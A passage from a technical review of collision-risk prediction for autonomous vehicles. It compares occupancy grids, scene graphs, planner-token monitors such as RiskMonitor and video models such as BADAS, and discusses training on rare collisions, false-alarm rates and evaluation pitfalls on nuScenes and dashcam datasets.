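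The mixture also leaves out the size of the other road user, because it uses only the predicted position of that road user's centre. If the corner of a 12-metre bus is about to hit the car, the bus's centre may still be 6 metres away. Both versions check only every half-second, and at 100 km/h the car covers 14 metres between checks, more than three times its own length. Neither accounts for objects that the detector did not report, or for cues such as a pedestrian's gaze.

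With 30 road users, the rule needs 180 box comparisons, and the mixture, with six paths per road user, needs 1,080 small calculations. Both take very little compute compared with the networks that produce the list, so an engineer can run the rule alongside any of the learned predictors below.

### Scene graphs

A scene graph represents road users and lanes as nodes and adds the links between them to the object list. To estimate risk, a network updates each node's vector with a weighted mix of its neighbours' vectors, so the ego vehicle's vector comes to reflect, for example, that the car ahead is closing on a stopped lorry. The network then pools all the nodes' vectors into one vector for that moment, passes the vectors for successive moments through a component with memory, and turns the result into a probability.

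In earlier graph predictors, engineers defined the relations by hand. If "near" means within 10 metres, for example, cars 2 and 9 metres away get the same link, and a car 11 metres away gets none. In *HGAT-CP*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead let the network learn the relations between vehicles and lanes from data. Its attention mechanism weights both individual neighbours and types of neighbour, such as vehicles and lanes. They report that it outperformed existing methods on public datasets on every metric they used.

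Learned relations remove the arbitrary cut-offs, but the graph still omits any object missing from the object list. It also has no natural way to represent things without a node, such as spilled gravel or the free space a car could swerve into. The graph is small, with 870 ordered pairs for thirty road users, so most of the computation at run time goes into the detection and tracking that supply the nodes.

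### Occupancy grids

A grid predictor starts from a network that forecasts an occupancy grid for each future moment. The program lays the ego vehicle's planned footprint over the forecast for the same moment and combines the cells underneath. With cells 1 metre wide, a footprint 4 metres long and 2 metres wide covers eight of them:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Front of car | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Second row | 0.10 | 0.05 |
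| Third row | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Rear of car | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The sum is 0.70. It equals the chance of contact only if no two cells can be full at once, which is roughly true for a single pedestrian in one cell. The sum is badly wrong for a lorry. If there is a 30% chance that a lorry will cover the whole footprint, all eight cells hold 0.30 and the sum is 2.4, which cannot be a probability. The true chance is 0.30, the value of the highest single cell. In general, the true chance lies somewhere between the highest cell and the sum. It cannot be calculated from the grid alone, because the grid records how likely each cell is to be full but not which cells fill together.

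Wang, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles from Spatio-Temporal Probabilistic Occupancy Heatmaps*, calculate a risk measure called PORA within a safety box around the car. The box's width is the car's width plus the length of the longest road user nearby, to allow for a side-on crash, and it extends forward by the car's stopping distance. For each cell in the box, the program multiplies the chance that the cell is occupied by the chance that an occupant there would mean a collision. That second chance is 1 close to the car and falls towards the edge of the box. PORA is the highest value among the cells.

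A grid doesn't record speeds, so PORA next adjusts for motion using the change in each cell's occupancy since the previous moment. It multiplies the cell's risk by exp(β × change), where β is a constant that engineers calibrate, and divides by exp(β) to keep the result between 0 and 1. The risk for that moment is the highest value in any cell.

The change in occupancy is only a partial substitute for speed. Across 704,261 simulated samples, its correlation with the change in distance between the two vehicles was −0.51. The program also skips the division for the first moment, so with β set to 1, a cell next to the car with a steady occupancy of 0.30 scores 0.30 at the first moment and 0.11 at every later one. Wang and colleagues intend a lower score for a road user who keeps the same position relative to the car, but a van that stays half a metre from the door for three seconds has not become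 safer. Taking the highest cell, which they describe as conservative, is more cautious than taking an average but gives the lowest figure consistent with the grid.

Their training choices matter more for pedestrians. To stop the network from predicting vehicles on pavements, they removed examples whose target was a pedestrian or cyclist and penalised any predicted occupancy outside the drivable area. In one version this cut the share of predicted occupancy off the road from 4.8% to 0.02%. But little in this training would lead the network to assign any probability to a child who is about to step off the kerb.

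A planner can also use the grid during training instead of computing a separate risk number. *OccDriver* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first generates several rough paths and forecasts a separate occupancy map for each, because other drivers respond to what the ego vehicle does. It approximates the car with a row of circles and penalises the planner whenever a circle comes within a safety margin of cells that are likely to be occupied. In the joint forecast, all road users' movements fit together, so the forecast may have another driver give way. For the first part of the path, *OccDriver* therefore also forecasts each important road user separately and uses the higher of the two values in each cell. This makes the planner allow for a driver who does not give way, and limiting it to the near future keeps the planner from becoming too cautious to move.

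Huang and colleagues point out that grids handle hidden objects and uncertain futures well but lose the details of individual road users and the exact shape of things. Smaller cells help with shape, but even at half a metre per cell, a map of 100 by 100 metres has 40,000 cells for each future moment. Combining the few dozen cells under the car takes little computation, so nearly all the computation goes into producing the map.

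### Planner tokens

An end-to-end planner has one token for the plan and one for each road user, and these tokens can keep some of the uncertainty that an object list drops. RiskMonitor uses them to estimate risk through loss prediction, in which a small second network is trained to predict how large the main network's error will be.

The error here is the training penalty, or loss, for coming too close to another road user. Calculating it requires knowing where the road users actually went, so it can be calculated for recordings but not while driving. Xiong and colleagues therefore kept the planner's weights fixed and ran it over recorded driving. At each moment they saved the plan token, the road-user tokens and whether the collision loss was above zero, which here meant that a road user came within 1 metre of the planned path. The monitor learns to predict from the tokens whether the loss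 was above zero. They did not train it to predict the size of the loss, because the size depends on how far the bounding boxes overlap and ignores speed, so a slow scrape along a parked car could produce a larger loss than a fast glancing blow.

The basic version, RiskMonitor-T, combines the tokens by cross-attention. It scores how well the plan token matches each road user's token, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 0 and −1 become weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The monitor takes the weighted average of the road users' vectors, and a small network computes a risk from it. Because the weights add up to one, a cyclist on a collision course can get less weight when there are dozens of other people in the street.

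The first of two things RiskMonitor-G adds to this design is relative geometry, a list of 119 numbers for each road user. Ninety-six of them give the distance and direction from the planned position to the forecast positions at each half-second, for the most likely path and for all six paths. The rest give the probability of each path and the road user's size, heading, class, detection score and current position. The monitor converts this list into a vector and adds it to the road user's token before cross-attention.

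The other addition is a small network that scores each road user separately. The monitor takes the largest of these scores, because one collision is enough:

risk = σ(score from cross-attention + largest score of any single road user)

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A cross-attention output of −2 alone gives a risk of 12%. Adding the cyclist's own score of 3 brings the total to 1 and raises the risk to 73%, however many harmless pedestrians are nearby.

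Xiong and colleagues tested the parts one at a time with UniAD, on recordings that they had not used for training:

| Version | AUROC | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens only (RiskMonitor-T) | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Tokens and geometry | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Tokens, geometry and largest single score (RiskMonitor-G) | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| RiskMonitor-G with box overlap as an extra input | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| RiskMonitor-G trained on mixed samples | 0.84 | 0.39 |

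Most of the gain comes from geometry. This is a little surprising, because the planner computes its forecast paths from the same tokens, so they should already contain that information. A small network trained on few collisions probably cannot learn to decode two paths and subtract one from the other. Adding the overlap between the boxes to the relative positions made no difference, and increasing the cross-attention from one layer to three did not help either.

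The test covered 150 scenes of about 20 seconds, so the exact scores are uncertain. The 95% interval for RiskMonitor-G's AP runs from 0.49 to 0.73. Its gain over the token-only version is clearer, at 0.16 to 0.36. It also beat that version on the other three planners that Xiong and colleagues tried.

A token monitor depends on the planner's perception. The tokens hold some trace of objects that the planner failed to detect, but UniAD passes on only the road users it tracks, so the monitor lacks the geometry of any others. When UniAD tracked no vehicles, the monitor had nothing to score, so Xiong and colleagues excluded 1,369 of the 6,019 test moments. In a car, the monitor would raise no alarm at such moments, whether the road was empty or the tracker had failed.

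The monitor needs little computation to run. It adds four small networks to one pass of the planner, while a deep ensemble, which measures uncertainty by comparing separately trained networks, needed five copies of the planner's later stages. The greater burden is the engineering time needed to find the right tensors in each planner's code and learn its conventions. Some planners store forecast positions as offsets from the object's centre and others as steps from the previous position, and confusing the two would make the geometry wrong without causing an error message. Retraining a planner also changes its tokens, so the monitor will normally need retraining too.

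### Video encoders

A video predictor does without the object list. It takes a short clip from a forward camera and outputs one number. For BADAS-1.0, Goldshmidt and colleagues started from V-JEPA 2, a network that Meta trained on general video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict features of the missing parts. The risk calculation runs as follows:

1. Take 16 frames covering two seconds, each reduced to 256 by 256 pixels.
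2. Cut the clip into 2,048 blocks, each 16 pixels square and two frames deep.
3. Pass the blocks through the encoder, which gives each one a vector of 1,024 numbers that also reflects the other blocks.
4. Form 12 weighted averages of those vectors, with weights that depend on the content, and join them into a single vector of 768 numbers.
5. Convert that vector into a collision probability with a small network.

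General video features were not enough by themselves. Goldshmidt and colleagues' predictor reached an AP of 0.77 with the encoder frozen and 0.94 when they trained the encoder too. RiskMonitor can leave its planner frozen because the planner has already learned to forecast traffic.

More data helped, but with diminishing returns. On Nexar's test set, where guessing gives an AP of 0.5, the model reached 0.86 with 1,500 training videos and 0.91 with 40,000. An open-source, camera-only program that warns when a detected object is too close scored 0.58. The model's lead over that program is weak evidence of how it would compare with factory-fitted systems, which usually combine a camera with radar.

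BADAS-2.0 keeps an encoder of the same size and adds a branch that predicts the encoder's features one second ahead. The final network takes both the present and the predicted features. BADAS-2.0 was also trained on much more data, including the clips that the first model helped to find. The table gives each model's AP on Nexar's challenge set, averaged over 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds before the event, and the share of safe clips it flagged. The times are for one prediction on an A100, a data-centre processor.

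| Model | Parameters | Mean AP | False-alarm rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BADAS-1.0 | 300 million | 0.925 | 10.9% | 2,500 ms |
| BADAS-2.0 | 300 million | 0.940 | 4.6% | 34 ms |
| BADAS-2.0-Flash | 86 million | 0.941 | 9.7% | 4.8 ms |
| BADAS-2.0-Flash-Lite | 22 million | 0.933 | 12.2% | 2.8 ms |
| BADAS-3.0 | 1 billion | 0.949 | not given | about 45 ms |

The first model took 2.5 seconds to make a prediction, which is too slow to be useful in a car, since at 8 metres per second the van scene is over in 1.5 seconds. Preparing the video took 2.2 of the 2.5 seconds, and Goldshmidt and colleagues cut that to under a millisecond by processing frames as they arrive. At eight frames a second, the model has 125 milliseconds for each prediction. On Jetson Thor, an onboard computer for robots and other machines, the full model takes 41 milliseconds and the smallest takes 5.9.

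The small versions needed an extra training stage because Meta had not released a small V-JEPA 2. Goldshmidt and colleagues compared three ways of training the 22-million-parameter network, using 888 clips of rare situations such as animals, fog and motorcyclists. Trained from scratch on labelled clips, the network had an AP of 0.693 and wrongly flagged 35.5% of safe clips. Training it first on 2.25 million unlabelled dashcam videos, by the same hide-and-predict method, raised the AP to 0.974 and cut the false-alarm rate to 20.6%. Adding distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one, raised the AP to 0.984 and cut the false-alarm rate to 9.1%.

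In distillation, the small model learns from the large model's outputs, which indicate how uncertain a prediction is, as well as from labels that mark each clip only as "dangerous" or "safe". Goldshmidt and colleagues soften these outputs, so that a 98% risk becomes about 73% and differences between confident predictions are easier to learn. For the first 3,000 steps, 60% of the training signal came from matching the softened outputs, 30% from the true labels and 10% from matching the large model's internal features. The last 1,000 steps used the true labels alone. Distillation halved the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold but barely changed the AP, which depends only on how clips are ranked, so it probably improved the score values more than the ranking.

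The large gain from unlabelled video does not show that the video has to be of driving, because the small network was compared only with a version that had no pretraining. In *BADAS-3.0*, Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini (2026) froze five large encoders, trained a separate risk network on each and measured agreement with BADAS-2.0. An encoder pretrained on dashcam video reached an AP of 0.893, compared with 0.877 for a V-JEPA 2 encoder of the same size pretrained on general video. Driving video helped more with estimating speed, reducing the average error from 1.89 to 1.27 metres per second.

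BADAS-3.0 uses this driving-trained encoder. The team, by then at the company Empiric Earth, pretrained it on about 110,000 hours of dashcam video. Four small networks use its features to estimate the car's speed, the path it has just driven, six possible future paths and the collision risk. The risk network learned from 1.88 million clips that BADAS-2.0 had scored. The true labels and the older model's scores counted equally at first, then the scores' share rose to 90% and finally to 100%.

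The new model's AP is within 0.02 of that of its teacher, BADAS-2.0, on every benchmark that Goldshmidt and colleagues used, and slightly higher on Nexar's. Its advantage is that one pass of the encoder now serves four purposes, and training for risk did not make the forecast paths worse. But the last stage of training used only BADAS-2.0's scores, so it was unlikely to correct mistakes learned from that model.

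The input resolution is low for judging distant hazards. In footage from BADAS-3.0's training cameras, a pedestrian 50 metres away is roughly 1.5 pixels wide and 9 high after the frame is shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels, which is about a twentieth of the area of one block. The single forward camera also misses everything beside and behind the car. A risk score alone does not identify the hazard, so the BADAS team uses heatmaps of the encoder's attention to help locate it. The heatmap's peak fell inside the annotated danger area in 52% of clips for BADAS-2.0 and in about 70% for the two smaller models, which had been pretrained on driving video, against 11.5% by chance.

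Large video-language models did worse at this task. After training on the BADAS data, Nvidia's 2-billion-parameter Cosmos-Reason2 reached an AP of 0.941 on the rare-situation clips, below the 22-million-parameter network. All these comparisons come from the companies that make BADAS, and its main test sets come from the same dashcam fleet as its training data, which favours the companies' own models.

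### Matching the representation to the job

The scores above don't show which representation is best, because the predictors predict different things. RiskMonitor estimates whether a planned path will come within a metre of somebody, while BADAS estimates whether the car carrying the camera will be in a crash or near-crash, whoever is driving. The AP figures also aren't comparable, because the share of dangerous cases differs between the test sets.

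For a driverless car, the most important question is whether the predictor takes the car's plan as input. The first two BADAS models don't, so they give the same score whether the car is about to brake or accelerate. They can warn of danger but can't compare two paths. Overlap rules, occupancy grids and token monitors can. BADAS-3.0 partly addresses this limitation with a separate network that uses the risk score and six candidate paths to pick a safer path.

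A video encoder is useful in a driverless car because it does not depend on the planner's object list. If the detector drops the woman behind the van, the overlap rule cannot recover her and a token monitor may not, but a separately trained video network could still respond to the sleeve and shoe in the image. It therefore makes sense to run several predictors together, including the overlap rule, which adds almost no computation and gives an alarm that anyone can check. However, running more predictors can produce more false alarms. Two predictors that each flag 5% of safe moments can together flag up to 10%.

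### Training when collisions are rare

A network that always predicts "safe" is right 92% of the time on a dataset where 8% of moments are dangerous. Ordinary training pushes the network towards that prediction because thousands of easy safe examples outweigh the few dangerous ones. Engineers counter this by changing which examples the network trains on or how much each one counts.

Undersampling balances the data but discards most of the safe examples, which the network could use to learn what harmless traffic looks like. Xiong and colleagues keep these examples by using an undersampled ensemble. In the earlier example of 80 dangerous and 920 safe moments, they would split the safe ones into four groups of 230 and train four networks, each on one group plus all 80 dangerous moments. Each network then trains on 26% dangerous moments instead of 8%, and together the networks use all the data.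 The final risk is the average of the four networks' outputs. With UniAD, the individual networks in RiskMonitor-G had an AP between 0.48 and 0.57, and the average of their outputs had an AP of 0.62.

They also use focal loss, which shrinks the penalty on examples that the network already gets right. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer:

focal loss = −α × (1 − p)² × log(p)

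If the network gives a safe moment a 5% risk and a dangerous moment only a 20% risk, p is 0.95 for the safe moment and 0.2 for the dangerous one. Without the squared term, the dangerous moment adds 31 times as much to the loss as the safe one. With the term, it adds about 8,000 times as much, so even a large number of easy safe examples has little influence. The factor α gives further weight to the rarer class. For the 80 dangerous and 230 safe moments above, α is 0.74 for dangerous moments and 0.26 for safe ones.

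These training adjustments distort the predicted probabilities. Going from 8% to 26% dangerous examples multiplies the odds of danger by four, so a score of 50% from such a network corresponds to about 20% at the original rate, before any effect of focal loss. Collisions in ordinary driving are far rarer than 8%, so the true probability there is lower still. Correcting the scores doesn't change their ranking, but an engineer who wants the car to brake at a stated probability has to recalibrate them first.

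The BADAS models rebalance more simply, by using the dangerous clips more often. For BADAS-1.0, Goldshmidt and colleagues found that showing each dangerous clip twice raised the AP only from 0.922 to 0.924. Randomly altering the clips, for example by adding artificial rain, shadow or blur, raised it to 0.931, and doing both raised it to 0.939. Repetition probably works better with alterations because the network does not get exactly the same clip again. For BADAS-2.0, about 88% of the training examples were safe, and the team sampled two safe examples for each dangerous one.

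The choice of safe examples also matters, because most safe driving is easy and more of it teaches the network little. Hard negatives are safe clips that look dangerous, such as a car that brakes late but stops in time at a side road. BADAS-2.0 takes its hard negatives from the confident false alarms of BADAS-1.0. The false-alarm rate on Nexar's challenge clips fell from 10.9% to 4.6% between the two versions, and Goldshmidt and colleagues credit the added negatives. The new version also had more dangerous clips, a different final network and changed training settings, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the negatives from that of the other changes. However, any near-collision that the annotators miss can end up among the hard negatives and teach the network to ignore a real danger.

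Mixup, another common way to enlarge a small training set, creates new samples by blending two existing ones and their labels. It made no significant difference to RiskMonitor-T, but when Xiong and colleagues applied it to RiskMonitor-G, the AP fell from 0.62 to 0.39, close to the 0.36 of the version without geometry.

They suggest that blending destroys the relation between the road user and the plan, and a simple case supports this. In one sample a cyclist is 4 metres to the left of the planned path, and in another a lorry is 4 metres to the right. Both are safe. An equal blend puts a road user at 0 metres, directly in the car's path, with the label "safe". Blending a dangerous sample with a safe one can label a wide gap as half dangerous. A network trained on many such samples learns that distance from the path is a poor guide to collisions. The same objection applies to any input made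 of distances, speeds or positions. Adding rain to a video avoids this problem because it leaves the other car where it was.

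## Measuring the predictor on recorded driving

About 8% of moments in RiskMonitor's test recordings are dangerous, as are about half of the clips in Nexar's challenge set. Danger is much rarer in ordinary driving, so a predictor that scores well on either set can still raise mostly false alarms in a car.

Suppose one moment in 10,000 is dangerous, and a predictor detects 90% of dangerous moments but also flags 1% of safe ones. In a million moments, it detects 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and flags 9,999 safe ones, so its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is only 0.9%. Detecting all 100 dangerous moments would raise the precision only to 1.0%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to 47%. Moura and colleagues also point out that an unnecessary reaction to a false alarm, such as sudden braking, can create a new danger.

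A sound test measures false alarms with particular care. It splits the recordings by scene, sets the alarm threshold without using the test data, compares the predictor with strong simple baselines, counts alarms per event and reports an uncertainty interval for each figure.

### From a false-alarm rate to alarms per hour

BADAS-2.0 wrongly flagged 4.6% of the safe clips in Nexar's challenge set. Each prediction uses two seconds of video, so an hour contains 1,800 non-overlapping windows. If ordinary driving resembled the safe clips, the model would flag about 83 windows an hour, or one every 43 seconds.

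Ordinary driving probably doesn't resemble the safe clips, because abrupt motion triggered the recording of even those. An hour on a quiet motorway has few such moments, so the real number of alarms there is likely to be lower. But the model makes eight predictions a second, which gives it 16 times as many chances to cross the threshold. Most of these extra predictions repeat the previous one, and a warning system would merge them into one alarm. The 4.6% is also based on only about 31 of some 670 clips, and its 95% interval runs from 3.3% to 6.5%, or roughly 60 to 115 alarms an hour. Measuring the real rate would require long recordings of uneventful driving.

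AUROC hides this problem because it gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate, including those that no driver would accept. Hicsonmez, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation*, also measured the area for low false-alarm rates only. On CAP, a large set of crash videos, their predictor scored 0.833 over all false-alarm rates, 0.481 over rates up to 10%, and 0.210 over rates up to 1%. Each score is the average detection rate over its range. With the 1% limit, the average detection rate 1.5 seconds before the crash was 2.5%.

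Scores also depend on how researchers cut the videos. Wang and colleagues scored predictors once a second throughout the videos in four pooled dashcam collections. The open version of BADAS, trained on 1,500 videos, reached an AUROC of 0.61 and a precision of 18%, while Wang and colleagues' own system reached 0.69 and 19%. Goldshmidt and colleagues tested the open model on three of the same collections, after removing crashes that did not involve the filming car, and its AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.87. Part of the difference comes from the long, five-second horizon of Wang and colleagues' labels. Their test set still does not represent ordinary driving, because 794 of its 1,219 videos contain an event.

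### Splitting the recordings and setting the threshold

nuScenes, the source of RiskMonitor's test recordings, has a labelled frame every half-second. Two neighbouring frames are almost the same picture. If an engineer assigns frames to training and testing at random, nearly every test frame has a close copy in the training data, and a network can score well by remembering the street. Xiong and colleagues plotted the planner's tokens and found that they form clusters by recording, which would make such memorising easy. All frames of a scene must therefore go to the same side of the split.

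Simulated scenes need the same care, because several can come from one recording. The 20 combinations of scene and scenario in NeuroNCAP come from only 14 recordings, and one recording is used for a head-on, a side-on and a stationary-obstacle scenario. Xiong and colleagues kept all versions of a recording together.

Splitting by scene does not test whether a predictor works with other cameras or in other countries. To test this, Hicsonmez and colleagues trained their predictor on CAP and ran it on Nexar's videos without further training. With false-alarm rates limited to 10%, it scored 0.36, about 0.15 lower than the same design trained on Nexar's data.

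Engineers also have to choose the threshold using data outside the test set. If they choose it after seeing the test results, the false-alarm rate they report may not hold on new driving. The right value can vary a good deal. For a braking experiment, Xiong and colleagues trained five copies of RiskMonitor-G on different groups of scenes and chose each threshold by the same rule on scenes held back from training. The thresholds ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, and the false-alarm rates on the held-back scenes ranged from 6% to 20%.

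### Simple baselines and the ego-speed shortcut

A network can score well on nuScenes without camera or lidar data. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) describes a small one that uses only the car's past path, speed and similar readings. It performed about as well as planners that use cameras or lidar, and its average distance from the human driver's path was about 20% lower. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that when camera-based planners also receive the car's speed, acceleration and turning angle, these readings largely determine the planned path. Much of the recorded driving is so simple that continuing the present motion comes close to what the human did.

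*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop tests against this criticism and attributes the problem to the choice of recordings and measures. That is a fair reply, but the problem remains for anyone who uses the standard recordings.

The collision measures also have faults. *DriveMamba* (2026) criticises the usual code for the nuScenes collision rate because it uses a grid, which is inaccurate near obstacles smaller than one cell, and assumes that the car's heading never changes. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) notes that UniAD's measure tests for collisions with a coarse box whose sides stay parallel to fixed axes. RiskMonitor's labels also use such boxes. A car 4.08 metres long and 1.85 metres wide, turned by 45 degrees, needs a square box 4.2 metres across, with more than twice the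 car's area. Plans that include a turn will therefore count as collisions more easily, and a monitor could gain some of its score by recognising turns.

Shortcuts can also come from how a dataset was put together. In CCD, a dashcam dataset, the crash videos are mostly low-quality YouTube clips, while the normal videos are high-quality recordings from a research dataset. Many published methods reach an AP above 0.99 on CCD, and *VAGNet* (2026) attributes this to the difference in picture quality.

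An engineer can look for shortcuts by training a very small network on inputs that should not be enough to predict well, such as the car's speed and its driving command (turn left, turn right or go straight). If that network scores nearly as well as the full predictor on the test set, a high score there does not show that a predictor uses its other inputs.

### Counting alarms per event

A planner that looks three seconds ahead will plan a path through the same pedestrian at several successive moments, so counting each moment separately would count one hazard as several successes or failures. Xiong and colleagues therefore count a run of consecutive alarms as one alarm event, which is false if no dangerous moment occurs during the run or in the three seconds after it. They count a run of dangerous moments as one collision episode, which the monitor detects if it raises an alarm at any time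 from three seconds before the episode starts until it ends.

The rule counts an alarm in an episode's last half-second as a detection, even if it comes too late for braking to help. It can also favor a monitor that is always in alarm, because a continuous alarm counts as only one event per scene. Lowering the threshold can therefore reduce the number of false alarms. Xiong and colleagues avoid this problem by lowering the threshold and stopping just before the false-alarm rate first exceeds the target. Reporting the share of driving time spent in alarm would also reveal the problem.

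Early alarms are harder to classify, because an alarm six seconds before a crash may be a correct prediction or a false alarm that happened to precede it. Goldshmidt and colleagues found such early predictions in every method they tested, and expect drivers to experience them as false alerts.

Average warning time is a poor way to compare models unless their false-alarm rates match. On the 888 clips of rare situations, the full BADAS-2.0 model warned before 91.3% of events, 1.31 seconds ahead on average. The smallest version warned before only 85.5%, but 1.46 seconds ahead on average. Goldshmidt and colleagues attribute the longer average to the small model catching only the obvious dangers, which take longer to develop. That cannot be the whole explanation, because if each missed event counts as zero seconds of warning, the small model still averages 1.25 seconds per event against 1.20,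 so it must have warned earlier in some cases. Both models used a threshold of 0.75, but the small one flags more than twice as many safe clips on Nexar's challenge set, and a model that raises alarms more readily also raises them earlier.

Hicsonmez and colleagues propose a Separation Score, which covers the whole video:

score = (1 − average risk before the first sign of danger + average risk after it) ÷ 2

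Averaging a predictor's risk scores over normal driving penalises high scores that tests on short windows near the crash can miss. But the average doesn't show how often the predictor would raise an alarm. A steady risk of 0.3 never crosses an alarm threshold of 0.5, while a risk that jumps from 0 to 1.0 in 30% of frames exceeds the threshold in all of those frames, yet both average 0.3.

### Intervals and small test sets

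Frames from the same scene are so alike that the 6,019 test frames carry much less information than 6,019 independent frames would. Xiong and colleagues allow for this with a bootstrap over scenes. They draw 150 scenes at random, with replacement, from the 150 test scenes, keep all the frames of each drawn scene, and recalculate the score. They repeat this 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. To compare two monitors, they score both on the same draws and take the interval of the difference. This works better than checking whether two separate intervals overlap, because a hard scene usually lowers both scores.

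Small test sets give wide confidence intervals. If a predictor detects 12 of the 13 relevant accidents in DAD, its detection rate is 92%, but the 95% interval runs from 64% to nearly 100%. Between BADAS-1.0 and BADAS-2.0, the AP on DAD fell from 0.94 to 0.92 while it rose on the two other older collections, and one badly ranked clip could explain the drop. The fog results in the rare-situation set appear to come from 14 dangerous clips. BADAS-2.0 warned in advance in all 14, but its true rate could still be as low as 77%.

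A test set with few safe clips misleads in the opposite direction. On DoTA, where about nine in ten clips are dangerous, BADAS-1.0 had an AP of 0.95 but an AUROC of only 0.72. RiskMonitor-G's results on UniAD show the same effect. When it caught half of the collisions, its precision was 63% on nuScenes, where 8% of moments were dangerous, and 95% on NeuroNCAP, where 50% were. Its AUROC was slightly lower on NeuroNCAP (0.87) than on nuScenes (0.90).

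### RiskMonitor on four planners

Xiong and colleagues tested RiskMonitor-G, the version that uses both tokens and geometry, on four end-to-end planners: UniAD, VAD, GenAD and SparseDrive. The table's three right-hand columns give the share of collision episodes it detected when the threshold allowed one false-alarm event in the stated time.

| Planner | AUROC | AP | AP of overlap rule | One per 2 min | One per minute | One per 30 s |
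|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 53% | 69% | 84% |
| VAD | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 34% | 46% | 71% |
| GenAD | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 48% | 69% | 77% |
| SparseDrive | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 54% | 58% | 73% |

The monitor reached an AUROC of about 0.90 on all four planners, but at one false alarm every two minutes it still missed about half of the episodes, and two-thirds on VAD. The simple overlap rule remained competitive at low alarm rates. At one false alarm per minute on SparseDrive, it found 66% of the episodes and RiskMonitor-G found 58%, although that difference could be due to chance. The monitor's gain in AP over the rule was clear on three planners but not on SparseDrive, where the interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.15.

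A "collision episode" here means that the planned path would have come within a metre of somebody. The recordings themselves show human drivers driving safely. The four planners produced such paths roughly once every half-minute, partly because Xiong and colleagues scored the plans before the final correction step that UniAD and SparseDrive apply. With that step on and without the one-metre margin, UniAD's collision rate is 0.6% at three seconds ahead, compared with 8.1% of moments counted as dangerous under RiskMonitor's label. Between a tenth and a fifth of the labelled collisions involved something the planner had not detected.

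Precision is much lower at realistic rates of danger. When the predictor catches half of UniAD's collisions with 63% precision, it also flags about 2.6% of safe moments. If one moment in 10,000 were dangerous, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of 0.2%.

Xiong and colleagues say these results do not show that the monitor is ready for use in a car. The test recordings total 50 minutes, which is too short to measure a rate such as one false alarm an hour. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one an hour would take three hours without a false alarm, and measuring a rate of about one an hour to within 20% would take around 100 hours. The researchers also used the test recordings to set the thresholds for the table. This is fair for comparing monitors at equal false-alarm rates, but an engineer who set the threshold in advance would probably get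 a different rate on new driving.

### An audit of monitors that use internal features

Like RiskMonitor, many monitors use features from inside the driving model, in the hope that these show signs of trouble that the output does not. In September 2026, Advani, Hogale and Kumar tested whether monitors need this access in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*. They trained a small network to predict whether VAD's plan would fail, using the model's internal planning features, a vector of 512 numbers. A second network of the same kind received only 24 numbers describing the driving command, the car's own motion, including its speed, and the planned path. A third received both sets of inputs. They kept the frames of each scene together when splitting the data and set all thresholds on training data.

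The table gives the AUROC for five definitions of failure.

| What counts as a failure | Internal features | Motion, command and path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the human's path above 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Sideways distance above 1 m after three seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final heading more than 10° off | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Planned path passes within 1 m of a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not given |
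| Planned path touches the road edge where the human's did not | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The internal features predict most failures well, but the 24 simple numbers predict them at least as well under almost every definition of failure. Adding the features to those numbers gave no statistically clear gain under any definition. The result was similar for LaneSegNet, a network that draws a map of the lanes. A monitor that used only the finished map reached an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.780 for one that used only internal features and 0.811 for one that used both.

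The comparison in the first row favours the simple numbers, because failure is defined by the distance between the planned path and the human's, and the monitor is given the planned path. Speed alone also helps predict failure. If the planner misjudges the human's speed by 10%, the average error over three seconds is about 0.9 metres at 5 metres per second and 2.6 metres at 15, so the same mistake counts as a failure only at the higher speed. Advani and colleagues therefore added the last two rows, where failure depends on the positions of other road users or road edges, which the 24 numbers don't include. The internal features still had no clear advantage in those rows.

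A weaker baseline could have reversed the conclusion. On a label that combined path error with collisions, the internal features scored 0.844, while the simple inputs (the car's motion, command and planned path) together scored 0.900. The car's motion and command scored 0.753, and the planned path and command scored 0.815, so the internal features would have looked valuable against either of these smaller baselines.

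The heading row shows another way to misread AUROC. The driving command alone gave an AUROC of 0.795, because heading errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Within sharp turns, where most heading errors happen, every monitor performed close to chance.

### Why the two studies appear to disagree

RiskMonitor-G reached an AUROC of 0.91 on VAD by using the planner's internals, but the audit found no benefit from them on the same planner and dataset. Differences in labels, inputs and baselines explain much of the conflict.

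The audit's main figures measure distance from the human's path, but a plan can be far from that path without being dangerous. The audit's closest measure to RiskMonitor's label is whether a plan passes within a metre of a road user, though the two still differ. Xiong and colleagues used boxes with fixed axes and included all labelled objects, and 7.7% of VAD's plans counted as dangerous. Advani and colleagues used boxes rotated to match each vehicle or pedestrian, and 12.8% counted as dangerous.

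Advani's simple baseline has no information about other road users, so it cannot calculate whether the planned path crosses theirs. RiskMonitor-G can, because it also receives the planner's forecasts of their paths. Those forecasts account for most of its gain over RiskMonitor-T. The studies agree that a planner's explicit outputs are very informative.

Xiong and colleagues did not test a baseline that used speed, command and planned path, so some of RiskMonitor's score may come from the ego-speed shortcut. They did test the plan token alone and the overlap rule, and both scored well below RiskMonitor-G on VAD.

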